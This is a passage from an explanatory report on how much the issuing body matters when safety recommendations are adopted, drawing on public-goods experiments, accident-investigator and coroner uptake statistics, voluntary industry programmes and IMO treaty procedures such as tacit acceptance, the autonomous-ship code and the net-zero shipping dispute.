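In all these games, a player who expected others to follow the advice had a reason to follow it too. The two chemical plants faced a different problem, because each gained by refusing even if its neighbour adopted. *Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007) studied a problem of this kind with 108 students at the University of Siena. The experiment varied only the amount requested, not the source of the request.

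Students in groups of six each received 20 tokens, to keep or to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.3 tokens to each of the six members. If all six gave everything, each would get back 36 tokens, but a student who put in one token recovered only 0.3 of it. The instructions stated a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session. Each student had a one-in-twelve chance of an audit, with a penalty of 1.2 tokens for each token below the minimum and an equal bonus for each token above it. On average this raised the return on each token contributed from 0.3 to 0.4, whatever the minimum. A selfish student would therefore give nothing in all three sessions.

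The students gave an average of 8.3 tokens with no minimum, 9.4 with a requested minimum of 4, and 15.1 with a requested minimum of 16. The request for 4 had no detectable effect, perhaps because most people were already giving more than that. The request for 16 raised contributions by about 80 percent without changing what anyone gained from contributing.

Students gave more when the stated minimum was higher partly because they expected others to give more. They guessed that the others would give 14.7 tokens on average when the minimum was 16, against 9.4 when there was none. But Galbiati and Vertova also asked how much each student would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. With others' contributions held fixed, the average answer still rose with the stated minimum, from 7.8 tokens to 10.3 and then 12.6. The request seems to have changed what students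 thought they ought to give, as well as what they thought others would give.

That is some of the better experimental evidence that people follow rules because they feel obliged to, but it has two weaknesses. Each minimum was used in a single session, so differences between the sessions could have affected the result. The request also came from the experimenters, whom students may have wanted to please. McAdams and Nadler raised that objection to earlier studies in which experimenters delivered the message themselves, and used student leaders for that reason.

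Stated minimums appear less powerful when people play repeatedly. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008), groups played the game over several rounds. Higher minimums again produced higher contributions, but contributions declined over time, and the minimum affected only how quickly they fell. Raising the minimum partway through increased contributions temporarily. An issuing body that tightens its recommendation after a few years might likewise get only a temporary increase in effort. The results in *How laws affect behavior* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2014) are more encouraging. Stated minimums had a sizeable effect even without incentives, and they strongly sustained cooperation once the experimenters added incentives too weak to make giving profitable. Light inspection combined with a clear request may therefore achieve more than its penalties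 alone would suggest.

Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025), in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, found that an imposed minimum lowered contributions from people who had previously given more than it required. Their minimum was compulsory, so the result may not carry over to advice. It is still a reason for caution about recommendations set at a level the weakest firms can meet, since the most careful firms might treat that level as sufficient.

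### From students to companies

Most of this evidence comes from undergraduates who were paid small sums. Players in McAdams and Nadler's experiment earned about $17 for an hour, including $10 for turning up. A company considering an expensive safety measure may take months to decide and has engineers who can check the evidence, so the issuer's name should matter less to it than to a student reading about submarines in an experiment.

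The opposite may also be true, because managers have to defend their decisions to directors, insurers and sometimes courts, and following a well-known body is easier to defend than following an obscure one, even if the managers consider both equally sound. The students had nobody to answer to, and their games did not include a legislature that might act if they refused, customers looking for a safety label, or a large market that could shut them out. The experiments give fair support to the explanations based on credible information and focal points, and some to felt obligation, but do not test the others.

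These experiments may also miss the main advantage of a famous issuer. A proposal from a UN agency gets press coverage and a place on the agenda of official meetings, so each company can assume that the others have seen it. Without that publicity, a company may never open a recommendation, and may have no idea whether its competitors have. The experiments remove this advantage by showing everybody the same message. Hovland and Weiss pointed out that their readers were a captive audience, and so was everyone who watched McAdams and Nadler's spinner. The 2-point difference between McAdams and Nadler's two kinds of leader is therefore a poor guide to how much more a shipping company would heed the IMO than an institute it had never heard of.

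## Statistics on who acts on safety recommendations

Accident investigators have recorded how regulators and companies responded to thousands of recommendations. These records can show how much adoption varies among recommendations from the same issuer. They cannot isolate the effect of the issuer's name, because different investigators rarely ask the same recipient for the same thing.

### The NTSB's acceptance rate

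The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it reports that recipients accept most of them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* gives an acceptance rate of 80.5 percent for 1988 and 82.2 percent for 2008. In the years between, the rate never rose above 82.5 percent or changed by more than 0.4 percentage points from one year to the next.

The acceptance rate is suspiciously steady. If the board closed 300 recommendations a year and each had an 82 percent chance of acceptance, luck alone would usually move the rate by two or three points a year. The figures are probably running totals since the board's founding in 1967, which a bad year could barely change. If addressees had accepted 82 percent of 10,000 past recommendations and then accepted only half of the next 300, the overall rate would still be 81 percent.

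The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations and closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable. Of those 76 closures, 88 percent were acceptable. Dividing 67 by 131 would be a mistake, because recommendations usually take several years to close and most of the 67 must have been issued in earlier years. The board also counts a recommendation to three companies once when issued but up to three times when closed.

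The board makes these judgements itself. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines an acceptable closure as one where the addressee did what the board asked or achieved the same purpose in another way. An unacceptable closure usually means that the addressee disagreed and the board saw no point in arguing further. If an addressee persuades the board that a recommendation would not work, the board files the case as "reconsidered", so the board's own mistakes don't have to count as refusals if it recognises them.

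### What happened to 187 aviation recommendations

A fixed group of recommendations is easier to interpret than an annual rate. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, traced all 187 that the board issued on aviation from 2015 to 2019. By 31 January 2025 the board had closed 80 acceptably and 29 unacceptably. It had reconsidered 4, dropped 5 as no longer applicable and left 69 open. The same numbers produce very different success rates:

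| Counted as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 acceptable closures | All 187 recommendations | 43% |
| 80 acceptable closures | The 109 closed with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable | 73% |
| 80 acceptable closures and 55 open cases with a plan the board accepts | All 187 recommendations | 72% |

Open cases count as failures in the 43 percent figure and are left out of the 73 percent figure. The share of favourable verdicts would be 84 percent if addressees eventually satisfied the board on all 69 open cases, and 45 percent if they satisfied it on none. The upper part of this range is more likely because the board had accepted the addressee's plan in 55 of the 69 cases. But plans can fail, as the FAA's proposed rule on infant seats did.

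Seventy percent of the recommendations went to the FAA, so the overall rate mostly reflects how one regulator responds to one investigator. However, the board made two of the recommendations to both the FAA and three organisations that provide air traffic control under contract. It asked them to include recent midair collisions in controllers' training and to brief their staff on the controllers' errors in those accidents. The contractors satisfied the board on both recommendations, while the FAA satisfied it on neither.

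The board made the same request of the contractors and the FAA, so its standing cannot explain why the contractors acted and the FAA didn't. Perhaps the contractors could change their training more easily because they were smaller, or were keener to look careful because they could lose their contracts. Two recommendations are too few to test these explanations, or to show that private organisations generally respond better than regulators.

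Neither request called for new equipment, so expense seems an unlikely reason for the FAA's response. In the full set, too, requests that sound cheap were no more successful than others. The board closed 26 recommendations that involved training and judged the result acceptable in 16 of them, or 62 percent. It judged the result acceptable for 21 of 25 recommendations about how people interact with hardware, or 84 percent. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, and Roggow, who classified the recommendations alone, did not test it. Hardware was also the most common subject of requests to aircraft manufacturers, so who received a recommendation may matter more here than what it asked for.

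### Delay and cost

Success rates also don't show how long addressees took to act. Even among the recommendations the board had closed, about a third had taken more than 1,766 days, or almost five years.

In 2016 the board recommended that the FAA require charter and air-taxi companies to have safety management systems, which are organised procedures for finding and controlling risks. By Roggow's count, the board reiterated this recommendation seven times. The FAA issued a rule in 2024, and the board closed the recommendation as a success that August.

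Two years after making that request, the board asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights with harnesses that passengers could not release quickly. The FAA did so three days later, but the two recommendations count equally in a success rate.

The NTSB had the same standing in both cases, but it had marked the harness recommendation urgent, and the FAA could address it with a simple prohibition. The recommendation on safety management systems required a new rule for a whole class of operators.

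The board has had less success with two related requests, that the same operators install flight data recorders and that they monitor the data. By January 2025 it had repeated these requests five and six times without an acceptable response. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, found that at least 19 people had died in later accidents that led the board to repeat its request for recorders, though this doesn't show that recorders would have saved them. Those accidents included the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

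Featherston and colleagues also examined the 1,396 aviation recommendations that the board had sent to the FAA since 2000. The board had either closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash. Where the board had graded the FAA's response unacceptable, the correspondence on 90 recommendations contained the word "cost", and the correspondence on at least 29 referred to cost-benefit analysis.

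Randy Babbitt, who led the FAA from 2009 to 2011, said that any rule the agency proposes must pass a cost-benefit analysis, while the board can recommend anything it thinks would improve safety. This gives the FAA a reason to reject a recommendation even when it agrees with the board about the hazard. A more prestigious issuer would face the same obstacle unless it could reduce the measure's cost or show that the benefits were larger.

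Some apparent refusals are also partial successes. In 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The board made 11 recommendations to the FAA, which carried out most of them. The board closed two without an acceptable result because the FAA had imposed the changes on airlines but not on other for-hire flights. Most passengers travel on airlines, so the FAA may have delivered much of the benefit of these two recommendations, even though both are failures in the tally.

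### What other investigators count

Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) cannot compel anyone to act on its recommendations. Addressees must reply within 30 days and explain any refusal, and the MAIB warns them that it will normally publish their reasons (MAIB, 2026). The MAIB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports that addressees accepted 85 percent of the 74 recommendations issued in 2024. By March 2025 they had carried out 32 and accepted another 31 but not yet carried them out. They had partly accepted 2, rejected 3 and not responded to 6.

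So the 85 percent measures adoption, and only 43 percent of the recommendations had led to completed action. The lowest rate that can be calculated from Roggow's data is also 43 percent, but the American recommendations were five to ten years old and the British ones at most about 13 months old, so more of the British promises will presumably turn into action. Still, the MAIB's chief inspector was concerned that some addressees could not commit to a date.

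On the railways, the regulator usually decides whether a company has done enough. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) lists 56 percent of the branch's 219 recommendations from 2021 to 2025 as closed. The regulator can close a recommendation because a company has acted or because it has justified not acting, so the figure includes both outcomes.

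After two passenger trains collided at Salisbury Tunnel Junction, for example, the RAIB asked Network Rail, which runs the tracks, to review its decision not to apply newer guidance to automatic braking equipment already in place. Network Rail replied that applying it across the whole network would not be reasonably practicable. The regulator obtained further evidence on the costs and benefits and closed the recommendation, but the RAIB recorded that it was still concerned about the underlying risk.

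The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), like the NTSB, grades responses to its recommendations itself. TSB (2025) announced that it had rated 84 percent of responses fully satisfactory, with 81 recommendations still outstanding. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission instead publishes what addressees report about their own progress, without checking it, in its *Safety recommendations status report 30 June 2025* (2025).

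| Investigator | Who judges | What the rate covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, 1988–2008 | The investigator | Recommendations it considers accepted | 80.5–82.5% |
| TSB, to March 2025 | The investigator | Responses it considers fully satisfactory | 84% |
| MAIB, 2024 | The investigator, from addressees' replies | Promises as well as completed work | 85% |
| RAIB, 2021–2025 | Usually the regulator | Completed action and justified inaction | 56% |

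Ranking these bodies by their rates would show very little about which has the most influence, because they count different things. The MAIB counts promises to act, and its rate would halve if it counted only finished work. The RAIB's rate would probably be higher if it counted promises too.

An investigator can become more influential while its uptake rate falls. The AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2024* (2025) lists 20 recommendations from Britain's air investigators and 103 safety improvements that the industry made in response to their investigations without waiting for a recommendation. For 2025, AAIB (2026) reported 9 recommendations and 97 such improvements. AIN's *UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch Warns of EV Battery Hazards in Review* (2026) notes that 9 was the fewest recommendations in at least a decade. The chief inspector, Robert Balls, attributed the change to close work with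 the industry.

Suppose investigators find 100 faults and companies fix 90 of them before the final report. The remaining 10 are likely to be the expensive or disputed ones. If the report makes one recommendation for each and companies follow 4, the uptake rate is 40 percent, although companies have dealt with 94 of the 100 faults. Investigators can't claim credit for all of the 90 early fixes, because companies might have made some of them without any investigation.

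### Coroners and the duty to reply

Coroners in England and Wales, who investigate unexplained and unnatural deaths, must send a report to anyone who might be able to prevent similar deaths. They issued 713 of these reports in 2024 and, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025*, 654 in 2025. A coroner describes the danger and leaves the remedy to the recipient, so the reports are not strictly recommendations, as *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* points out.

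Recipients have 56 days to reply with the action they propose or their reasons for taking none, but they face no penalty for not replying. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began to publish the names of those who had not replied. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) cites the Chief Coroner's finding that 16 reports from 2024, just over 2 percent, still lacked a reply.

Researchers who did their own search for replies found far fewer. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, based on reports about 219 deaths, found replies from fewer than half of the recipients. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* (2026) cites research in which 62 percent of reports on maternal deaths had received no reply.

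These findings may be compatible. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) names a recipient only after a coroner's office has confirmed that no reply arrived, and the judiciary removes the name if a reply comes later. The opioid researchers could count only published replies, and their study covered a period before the judiciary began naming non-responders. Naming may have improved the reply rate, but the difference in counting methods makes it impossible to say by how much.

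Reply rates also depend on who receives the report. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* looked at coroners' reports about these deaths and found that 51 percent of National Health Service bodies had replied, compared with 5 of 17 government recipients and 4 of 21 professional bodies. A hospital that treated the patient probably has more reason to reply than a professional body that had no contact with them.

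An organisation may also reply without promising any action. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises a 2023 study in which Baker and colleagues examined 210 replies about deaths related to mental health. The researchers found generic answers that ignored the coroner's concerns, references to existing policies that would not have prevented the deaths, and attempts to blame other organisations.

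Australian researchers have come closer to measuring what coroners themselves achieve. Since November 2009, organisations in Victoria have had three months to answer a coroner's recommendation, and the court has had to publish their answers. For *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?* (2014), Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues surveyed 153 recipients, of whom 90 responded. These 90 had received 164 recommendations, of which they had implemented 37 percent and rejected 27 percent. For the remaining 36 percent, they had taken the recommended action for some other reason.

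Recipients took the recommended action for 73 percent of recommendations, about twice the share for which they credited the recommendation, so checking only whether the action took place would overstate the recommendations' influence. When recipients had acted for another reason, they most often cited their own investigation or the death itself. Recommendations arrived almost three years after the death on average, which left plenty of time to act beforehand. In 12 of the 59 cases, though, recipients cited the coroner's investigation as a prompt, so coroners had some influence apart from their recommendations.

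The NTSB's rates may also credit the board for some changes it didn't cause. The board classifies a recommendation as reconsidered if the addressee was complying before it arrived. But if the addressee was going to act a year later anyway, the recommendation would still count as a success.

Victoria introduced its duty to reply because of concerns that organisations often ignored coroners. Sutherland and colleagues found no clear sign that the duty increased compliance. A 2008 study had found that Victorian organisations accepted 39 percent of recommendations at least in part, which is close to the later 37 percent. The comparison is rough because the earlier researchers could not establish what had happened to another 34 percent.

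The organisations thought publicity had some effect. They cited their reputation as an important reason for implementing 62 percent of the recommendations they adopted, and the requirement to reply publicly for 52 percent. They cited the prevention of death or injury for 93 percent, although few managers would tell a researcher that this was unimportant. When they rejected a recommendation, they more often called it impractical or irrelevant to their work than too expensive. Only half of the organisations expected the recommendations they had received to prevent deaths or injuries, so better recommendations might have raised uptake more than stronger pressure to reply.

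The NTSB's higher rates may also be partly due to follow-up. The board and a recipient may exchange several dozen letters about one recommendation, whereas under official guidance in England, coroners would exceed their powers by chasing a missing reply. But the board also specialises in transport, sends most of its aviation recommendations to a regulator that can bind a whole industry, and grades the outcome itself. Any of these could explain part of the gap between its rates and the Victorian coroners'.

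### Companies in voluntary programmes

Investigators and coroners make new requests after particular accidents or deaths. Companies that join a voluntary programme sign up to a standing set of practices, and researchers can compare them with companies that don't join.

Nicole Darnall, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2010) compared business participation in environmental programmes sponsored by governments and by industry. This bears directly on whether the issuing body matters, but joining a programme shows only adoption. A company that expects an inspection might also join a regulator's programme to make a good impression, whatever it thinks of the regulator's expertise. And if the two kinds of sponsor ask for different things, companies may be choosing based on the requirements rather than the sponsor.

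Evidence on what such programmes achieve is mixed. King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care sped up cuts in emissions, but Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later concluded that it had made accidents at American chemical plants less likely. Both findings could be right, because a company has more to gain from following the parts of a code that prevent explosions. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

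Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep a promise to regulate themselves, studying American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. These facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

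The finding on threats complicates the theory that companies adopt voluntary measures to avoid something worse. A threat could persuade more companies to sign up even if a smaller share of them comply. For example, in an industry of 100 firms, 20 might join a programme unprompted and 15 of them follow through, while under a threat 60 might join and 24 follow through. The share of members that comply would be 40 percent instead of 75, but nine more firms would be taking the precautions. An issuing body that wants fewer accidents would probably prefer the second outcome, although the first provides a more reliable list of careful firms.

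## How international agreements turn recommendations into obligations

The NTSB and the English coroners have to persuade others to act on their recommendations. At the IMO, the UN agency for shipping, the governments that issue a recommendation can later write it into a treaty themselves. They have done this with traffic lanes and a code on managing ships safely, for example. Because the same body issues both the recommendation and the binding rule, the IMO's record helps to show how much depends on the procedure and the subject rather than on the issuing body.

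### From a proposal to a port inspection

In January 2026 the Bahamas, the Marshall Islands and Panama asked the IMO to clarify an ambiguous rule on the colour of seat harnesses in lifeboats. IMO's *Proposal for a new output to amend paragraph 4.6.3.1* (2026) lists three industry co-sponsors, which represent shipowners, classification societies and ship managers. Industry bodies have no vote at the IMO, but they can get a subject onto its agenda by finding governments to propose it with them. As a result, others may have supplied much of the content of a text later issued in the IMO's name.

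The Maritime Safety Committee, which is open to every member state, decides whether to take up a proposal and usually has specialists work on it. Often it issues guidelines first. In May 2026 it approved interim guidelines for ships that burn hydrogen or ammonia, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). A longer code may go to the Assembly, the meeting of all member states, which can pass a resolution recommending that governments apply it. Neither step is binding, and neither needs much support. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records a resolution on the safety of ships around the Strait of Hormuz that passed by 59 votes to 2, with 33 abstentions, when 31 votes in favour would have been enough.

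To make a code binding, governments amend SOLAS so that one of its regulations names the code and requires ships to follow it. This is incorporation by reference, using a treaty instead of a statute. The codes that SOLAS now makes binding include those on lifesaving equipment, high-speed craft and dangerous cargo. Any later change to such a code has to go through the treaty's amendment procedure, so the specialists who maintain the code can't bind anyone on their own.

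i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces that procedure, Article VIII of SOLAS 1974. The IMO's secretary-general circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the committee considers it. At least one-third of the treaty's parties must be present for the vote, and two-thirds of those voting must be in favour. SOLAS had 162 parties in 2016 and now has about 168, so 38 votes would be enough at the minimum attendance of 56. Actual votes are rarely so thin. In May 2026, 125 parties took part when the committee unanimously changed the dangerous goods code.

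Unless enough governments object before 1 July 2027, those changes count as accepted on that date and enter into force on 1 January 2028. Governments may apply them voluntarily from January 2027.

The obligation then falls on governments, which impose it on shipowners through national law. Under IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (SOLAS, 1974), each party promises to pass the laws needed to give the treaty full effect. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (acts.co.za, 1951), for example, includes the convention as a schedule. The flag state, or a classification society acting for it, surveys each ship and issues a certificate, and inspectors in foreign ports check the ship against it. A 1978 protocol to SOLAS requires its parties to treat ships from countries outside the treaty no more favourably than their own, so an owner gains little by registering a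 ship in such a country.

A government can still fail to implement a rule it voted for at the IMO. Since 2016 the IMO has required audits of how well its members implement its rules, and it reports that the first cycle covered 168 states, or 94 percent of the membership. Auditors can ask for a plan of corrective action but can't penalise a government that ignores one.

### Tacit acceptance

Between 1966 and 1973, the IMO's members adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention. None took effect, because too few governments formally accepted them, according to the IMO. Formal acceptance could require parliamentary time for a technical point about ships. Opposition probably does not explain all six failures, since governments had approved the changes at the IMO and later put them into a new convention in 1974. That convention came into force in May 1980, about fourteen years after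 the first amendments were adopted.

The 1974 convention also began to treat a government's silence as acceptance. Under this procedure, called *tacit acceptance*, an amendment to most of the technical rules takes effect unless more than one-third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Governments have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year. The amendment takes effect six months after that period ends.

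With 168 parties, the two procedures compare as follows:

| | Formal acceptance by two-thirds | Tacit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Letters needed to bring an amendment into force | 112 acceptances | None |
| What it takes to stop the amendment | 57 governments that do nothing | 57 written objections, or objections from parties with half of world tonnage |

Whether an amendment becomes binding can depend on how the procedure treats governments that don't reply, even if every government's opinion of the amendment and of the IMO stays the same. Suppose that 100 governments accept an amendment in writing, 8 object and 60 never reply. Under the older procedure, the amendment fails because it is 12 acceptances short. Under tacit acceptance, it enters into force for the 160 countries that did not object, provided the 8 objectors have less than half of the tonnage.

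The 8 objectors are not bound, but other parties no longer have to recognise their ships' certificates on the subject of the amendment, so a shipowner could have trouble in a foreign port because its government objected. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, and the other parties must continue to recognise its certificates.

Article VIII also limits which amendments can bind a state that stays silent. Changes to the treaty's main articles and to its first chapter, which covers general matters such as surveys and certificates, need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bind only the governments that accept them. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, new rules on a ship's structure apply only to ships whose construction begins after the rules take effect. Owners therefore do not have to rebuild existing ships, which probably prevents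 some objections.

The IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The contrast with the 1960 convention is strong evidence that the procedure matters, because the same organisation was amending rules on the same subject. However, the contrast may slightly overstate the effect. Delegates who know that an amendment will bind their governments unless those governments object have more reason to oppose it in committee, so some proposals that would once have passed and then stalled may now never reach a vote.

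The tonnage test also gives a few countries a great deal of power. In May 2026 the committee approved draft SOLAS amendments that would give coastal states free position reports on ships near their shores, which could help dozens of these states find ships in distress. Coastal states now pay for the reports, and their fees support the system's data centres. Bureau Veritas' *Class & statutory* reports that the Bahamas, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Liberia expressed reservations. These four of the 168 parties register close to half of the world's merchant tonnage, and Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) warns that reservations could stop the amendments on the tonnage test.

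### Aviation, dangerous goods and food

Treaties in other fields give recommendations legal force in different ways. The most important differences in practice are what a government must do if it disagrees with a standard and what happens to that government afterwards.

| Standard | What a government that disagrees must do | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| IMO codes named in SOLAS | Object in writing before the deadline | Other countries may reject its ships' certificates on that subject |
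| Civil aviation standards | Notify the UN's aviation agency of the difference | Other countries may refuse entry to aircraft or crew that fall short |
| UN model rules on dangerous goods | Nothing, unless a treaty it has joined makes them binding | Whatever that treaty provides |
| Codex food standards | Justify any stricter rule scientifically | It may lose a trade dispute and face tariffs |

The Chicago Convention of 1944 governs civil aviation. In Article 37, states promise to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes standards for them to follow. Under Article 90, a new set of standards needs a two-thirds vote of ICAO's governing council and then takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. Blocking it would take 97 of the 193 members, which would be harder than blocking a SOLAS amendment.

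A single state, however, can easily opt out. Article 38 allows a government that finds a standard impracticable to keep its own rule, as long as it tells ICAO how the two differ. After an amendment, it has 60 days to do so. Aviation standards are therefore only weakly binding, because a government must either comply or report that it doesn't. These reports are useful to foreign airlines and regulators, but only if governments file them.

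Much of the pressure to comply comes from countries that airlines want to fly to. In 2021 the American FAA decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2023. ICAO wrote the standards, but the American market made it expensive for Mexico to fall short of them, as Drezner's theory predicts.

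The rules on dangerous goods began with a committee of experts that advises the UN's Economic and Social Council. Its first recommendations appeared in 1956 and covered matters such as how to classify, package and label explosives or corrosive liquids. The recommendations are now written as model regulations, and the bodies responsible for each kind of transport adapt them. The IMO's members first recommended a code for ships in 1965, and SOLAS made most of it binding on 1 January 2004.

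Governments and shippers had good reason to use the code in the meantime. A drum of acid may travel by lorry, ship and lorry again, and if an exporter labels it differently from everyone else, a carrier may refuse it. Labelling is largely a coordination problem, so that part of the code could work without legal force. Packaging is harder because stronger drums cost more. By 2004 many seafaring countries had already put the code into their own law, so complying with SOLAS required less change than it would have in 1965. The UN committee still revises its model rules every two years, and the changes the IMO adopted in May 2026 are part of that cycle.

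A trade agreement gave international food standards legal weight without changing their text. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, publishes standards on subjects such as pesticide residues. Governments could formally accept each one, but many never did. Then the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, in force since 1995, required members to base their food safety rules on international standards and named the Codex as the source of those standards. A rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful, while a government that wants stricter protection needs a scientific justification.

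Governments that might once have ignored an unwelcome Codex recommendation immediately had a reason to fight it. In July 1995 Codex members approved residue limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The European Union banned such beef, and the limits could now help exporters challenge the ban. A 2012 vote on ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, was even closer, at 69 to 67. An issuing body that gains legal influence may therefore lose some of the reputation for neutral expertise that made it an obvious choice for that role.

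The European Union lost the trade dispute over hormones in 1998 because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment. The appeal judges also held that governments need not copy Codex standards exactly. The Union kept its ban, and the United States imposed tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. Giving the standards legal weight had made refusal expensive, but an economy as large as the Union's could afford the tariffs.

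### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO's members sometimes plan every step from recommendation to obligation in advance. In May 2026, after nearly a decade of negotiations and trials, they adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can operate to some degree without human involvement. The code covers cargo ships that software navigates and ships that people control from an office ashore.

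IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (MASS Code) requires the designers of an autonomous ship to define the conditions in which it can operate safely, and a "fallback state" for it to enter when it can't stay within them. Humans must be able to oversee the ship, and its master remains responsible for it even when ashore. These requirements are still recommendations, because the committee only "invites" governments to apply the code from 1 July 2026, and the detailed provisions mostly use "should". But the code also states that it was developed "in such a way as to facilitate future transition to mandatory status".

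The plan has these stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Governments may begin to apply the voluntary code |
| From December 2026 | The committee designs a trial period, to collect experience of using the code |
| 2028 | Work begins on a mandatory version and a new SOLAS chapter |
| By 1 July 2030 | The committee adopts the mandatory version |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory version enters into force |

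The code is voluntary for governments, but owners have a reason to follow it before 2032 because it may be the easiest way to get permission to sail. Autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS, whose rules assume a crew on board. Where those rules are impracticable or insufficient, a flag state can apply the code and record any resulting exemptions on the ship's certificates. An owner who ignored the code would have to find another way to convince the flag state, and perhaps foreign ports, that a ship with nobody on the bridge is safe.

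The planned date may also influence owners who are ordering ships now, if they believe it, because a large ship lasts about 25 years and will spend most of its life under the mandatory rules. But several delegations told the committee that 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept its target of adopting the mandatory version by 2030 but conceded that it might have to revisit that target. It also ran out of time to design the trial period and postponed that work to its next meeting, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules for 14 to 18 December.

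A trial period lets governments correct mistakes before a rule becomes hard to change, which matters with a new technology. For instance, the committee has left the training of remote operators to general provisions for now, with guidance to follow during the trial and binding standards later. But the trial may produce little evidence, because few crewless ships exist. The current stage of Japan's main project uses four vessels and two control centres. Owners who volunteer are also likely to be more capable, so a code that works for them might not work for a careless owner who has to comply in 2032.

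### The dispute over net-zero shipping

Tacit acceptance is much less useful when a strong minority opposes a rule. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved draft rules called the Net-Zero Framework, with 63 states in support. Ships would have had to emit less greenhouse gas per unit of energy they used, and owners of ships that missed the targets would have had to pay. According to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025), the rules would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide. The committee planned to adopt them that October as an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, so that they would enter into force in 2027.

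The United States threatened countries that supported the framework with tariffs, port charges, sanctions and visa restrictions. In October, governments voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) describes the threats and the motion. Postponement needed only a simple majority, whereas adoption would have needed two-thirds of the treaty parties voting. If only the 49 governments that opposed the delay had voted for the framework, it would have received 46 percent of the 106 votes.

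Winning the vote might not have been enough either. MARPOL also uses tacit acceptance with a tonnage test, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that supporters feared a narrow victory because states with over half of the tonnage could later overturn it. Liberia, one of the largest flag states, was among the opponents, and Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which also have large fleets, threatened to break with the rest of the European Union.

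In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The framework survived the committee's spring meeting unchanged, and members planned to reopen the session on it on 4 December but never did. Instead, they approved an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker in several respects. The framework had set two levels of emissions targets, with different charges for missing each. The outline begins with a single level and leaves the figures open. It also includes an option for owners who miss a target to invest in projects that cut shipping emissions, possibly earning a return, instead of paying into a fund. That idea came from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

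Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that forcing a decision could have made later work harder, since governments still have to agree on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao (2026), *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Negotiators will take up the new text in April 2027. Substantive changes must circulate for six months before adoption (Cyprus Mail (2026), *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay*), and MARPOL requires at least another 16 months before an amendment takes effect. If governments settle the wording in April, the rules could enter into force in early 2029 at the earliest. The outline assumes entry into force in 2029, with ships having to comply from 2030. Tonga has warned that the remaining disagreements may be impossible to resolve.

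That same week, the committee agreed without such trouble on new certification rules for ship engines, to apply from July 2028, and stricter checks on ballast water treatment, to apply from May 2029, according to newmoney's *Ο Διεθνής Ναυτιλιακός Οργανισμός (ΙΜΟ) βάζει στο τραπέζι νέο πλαίσιο* (2026). The committee's standing was probably the same for every agenda item, so it is unlikely to explain why these subjects were easier to settle.

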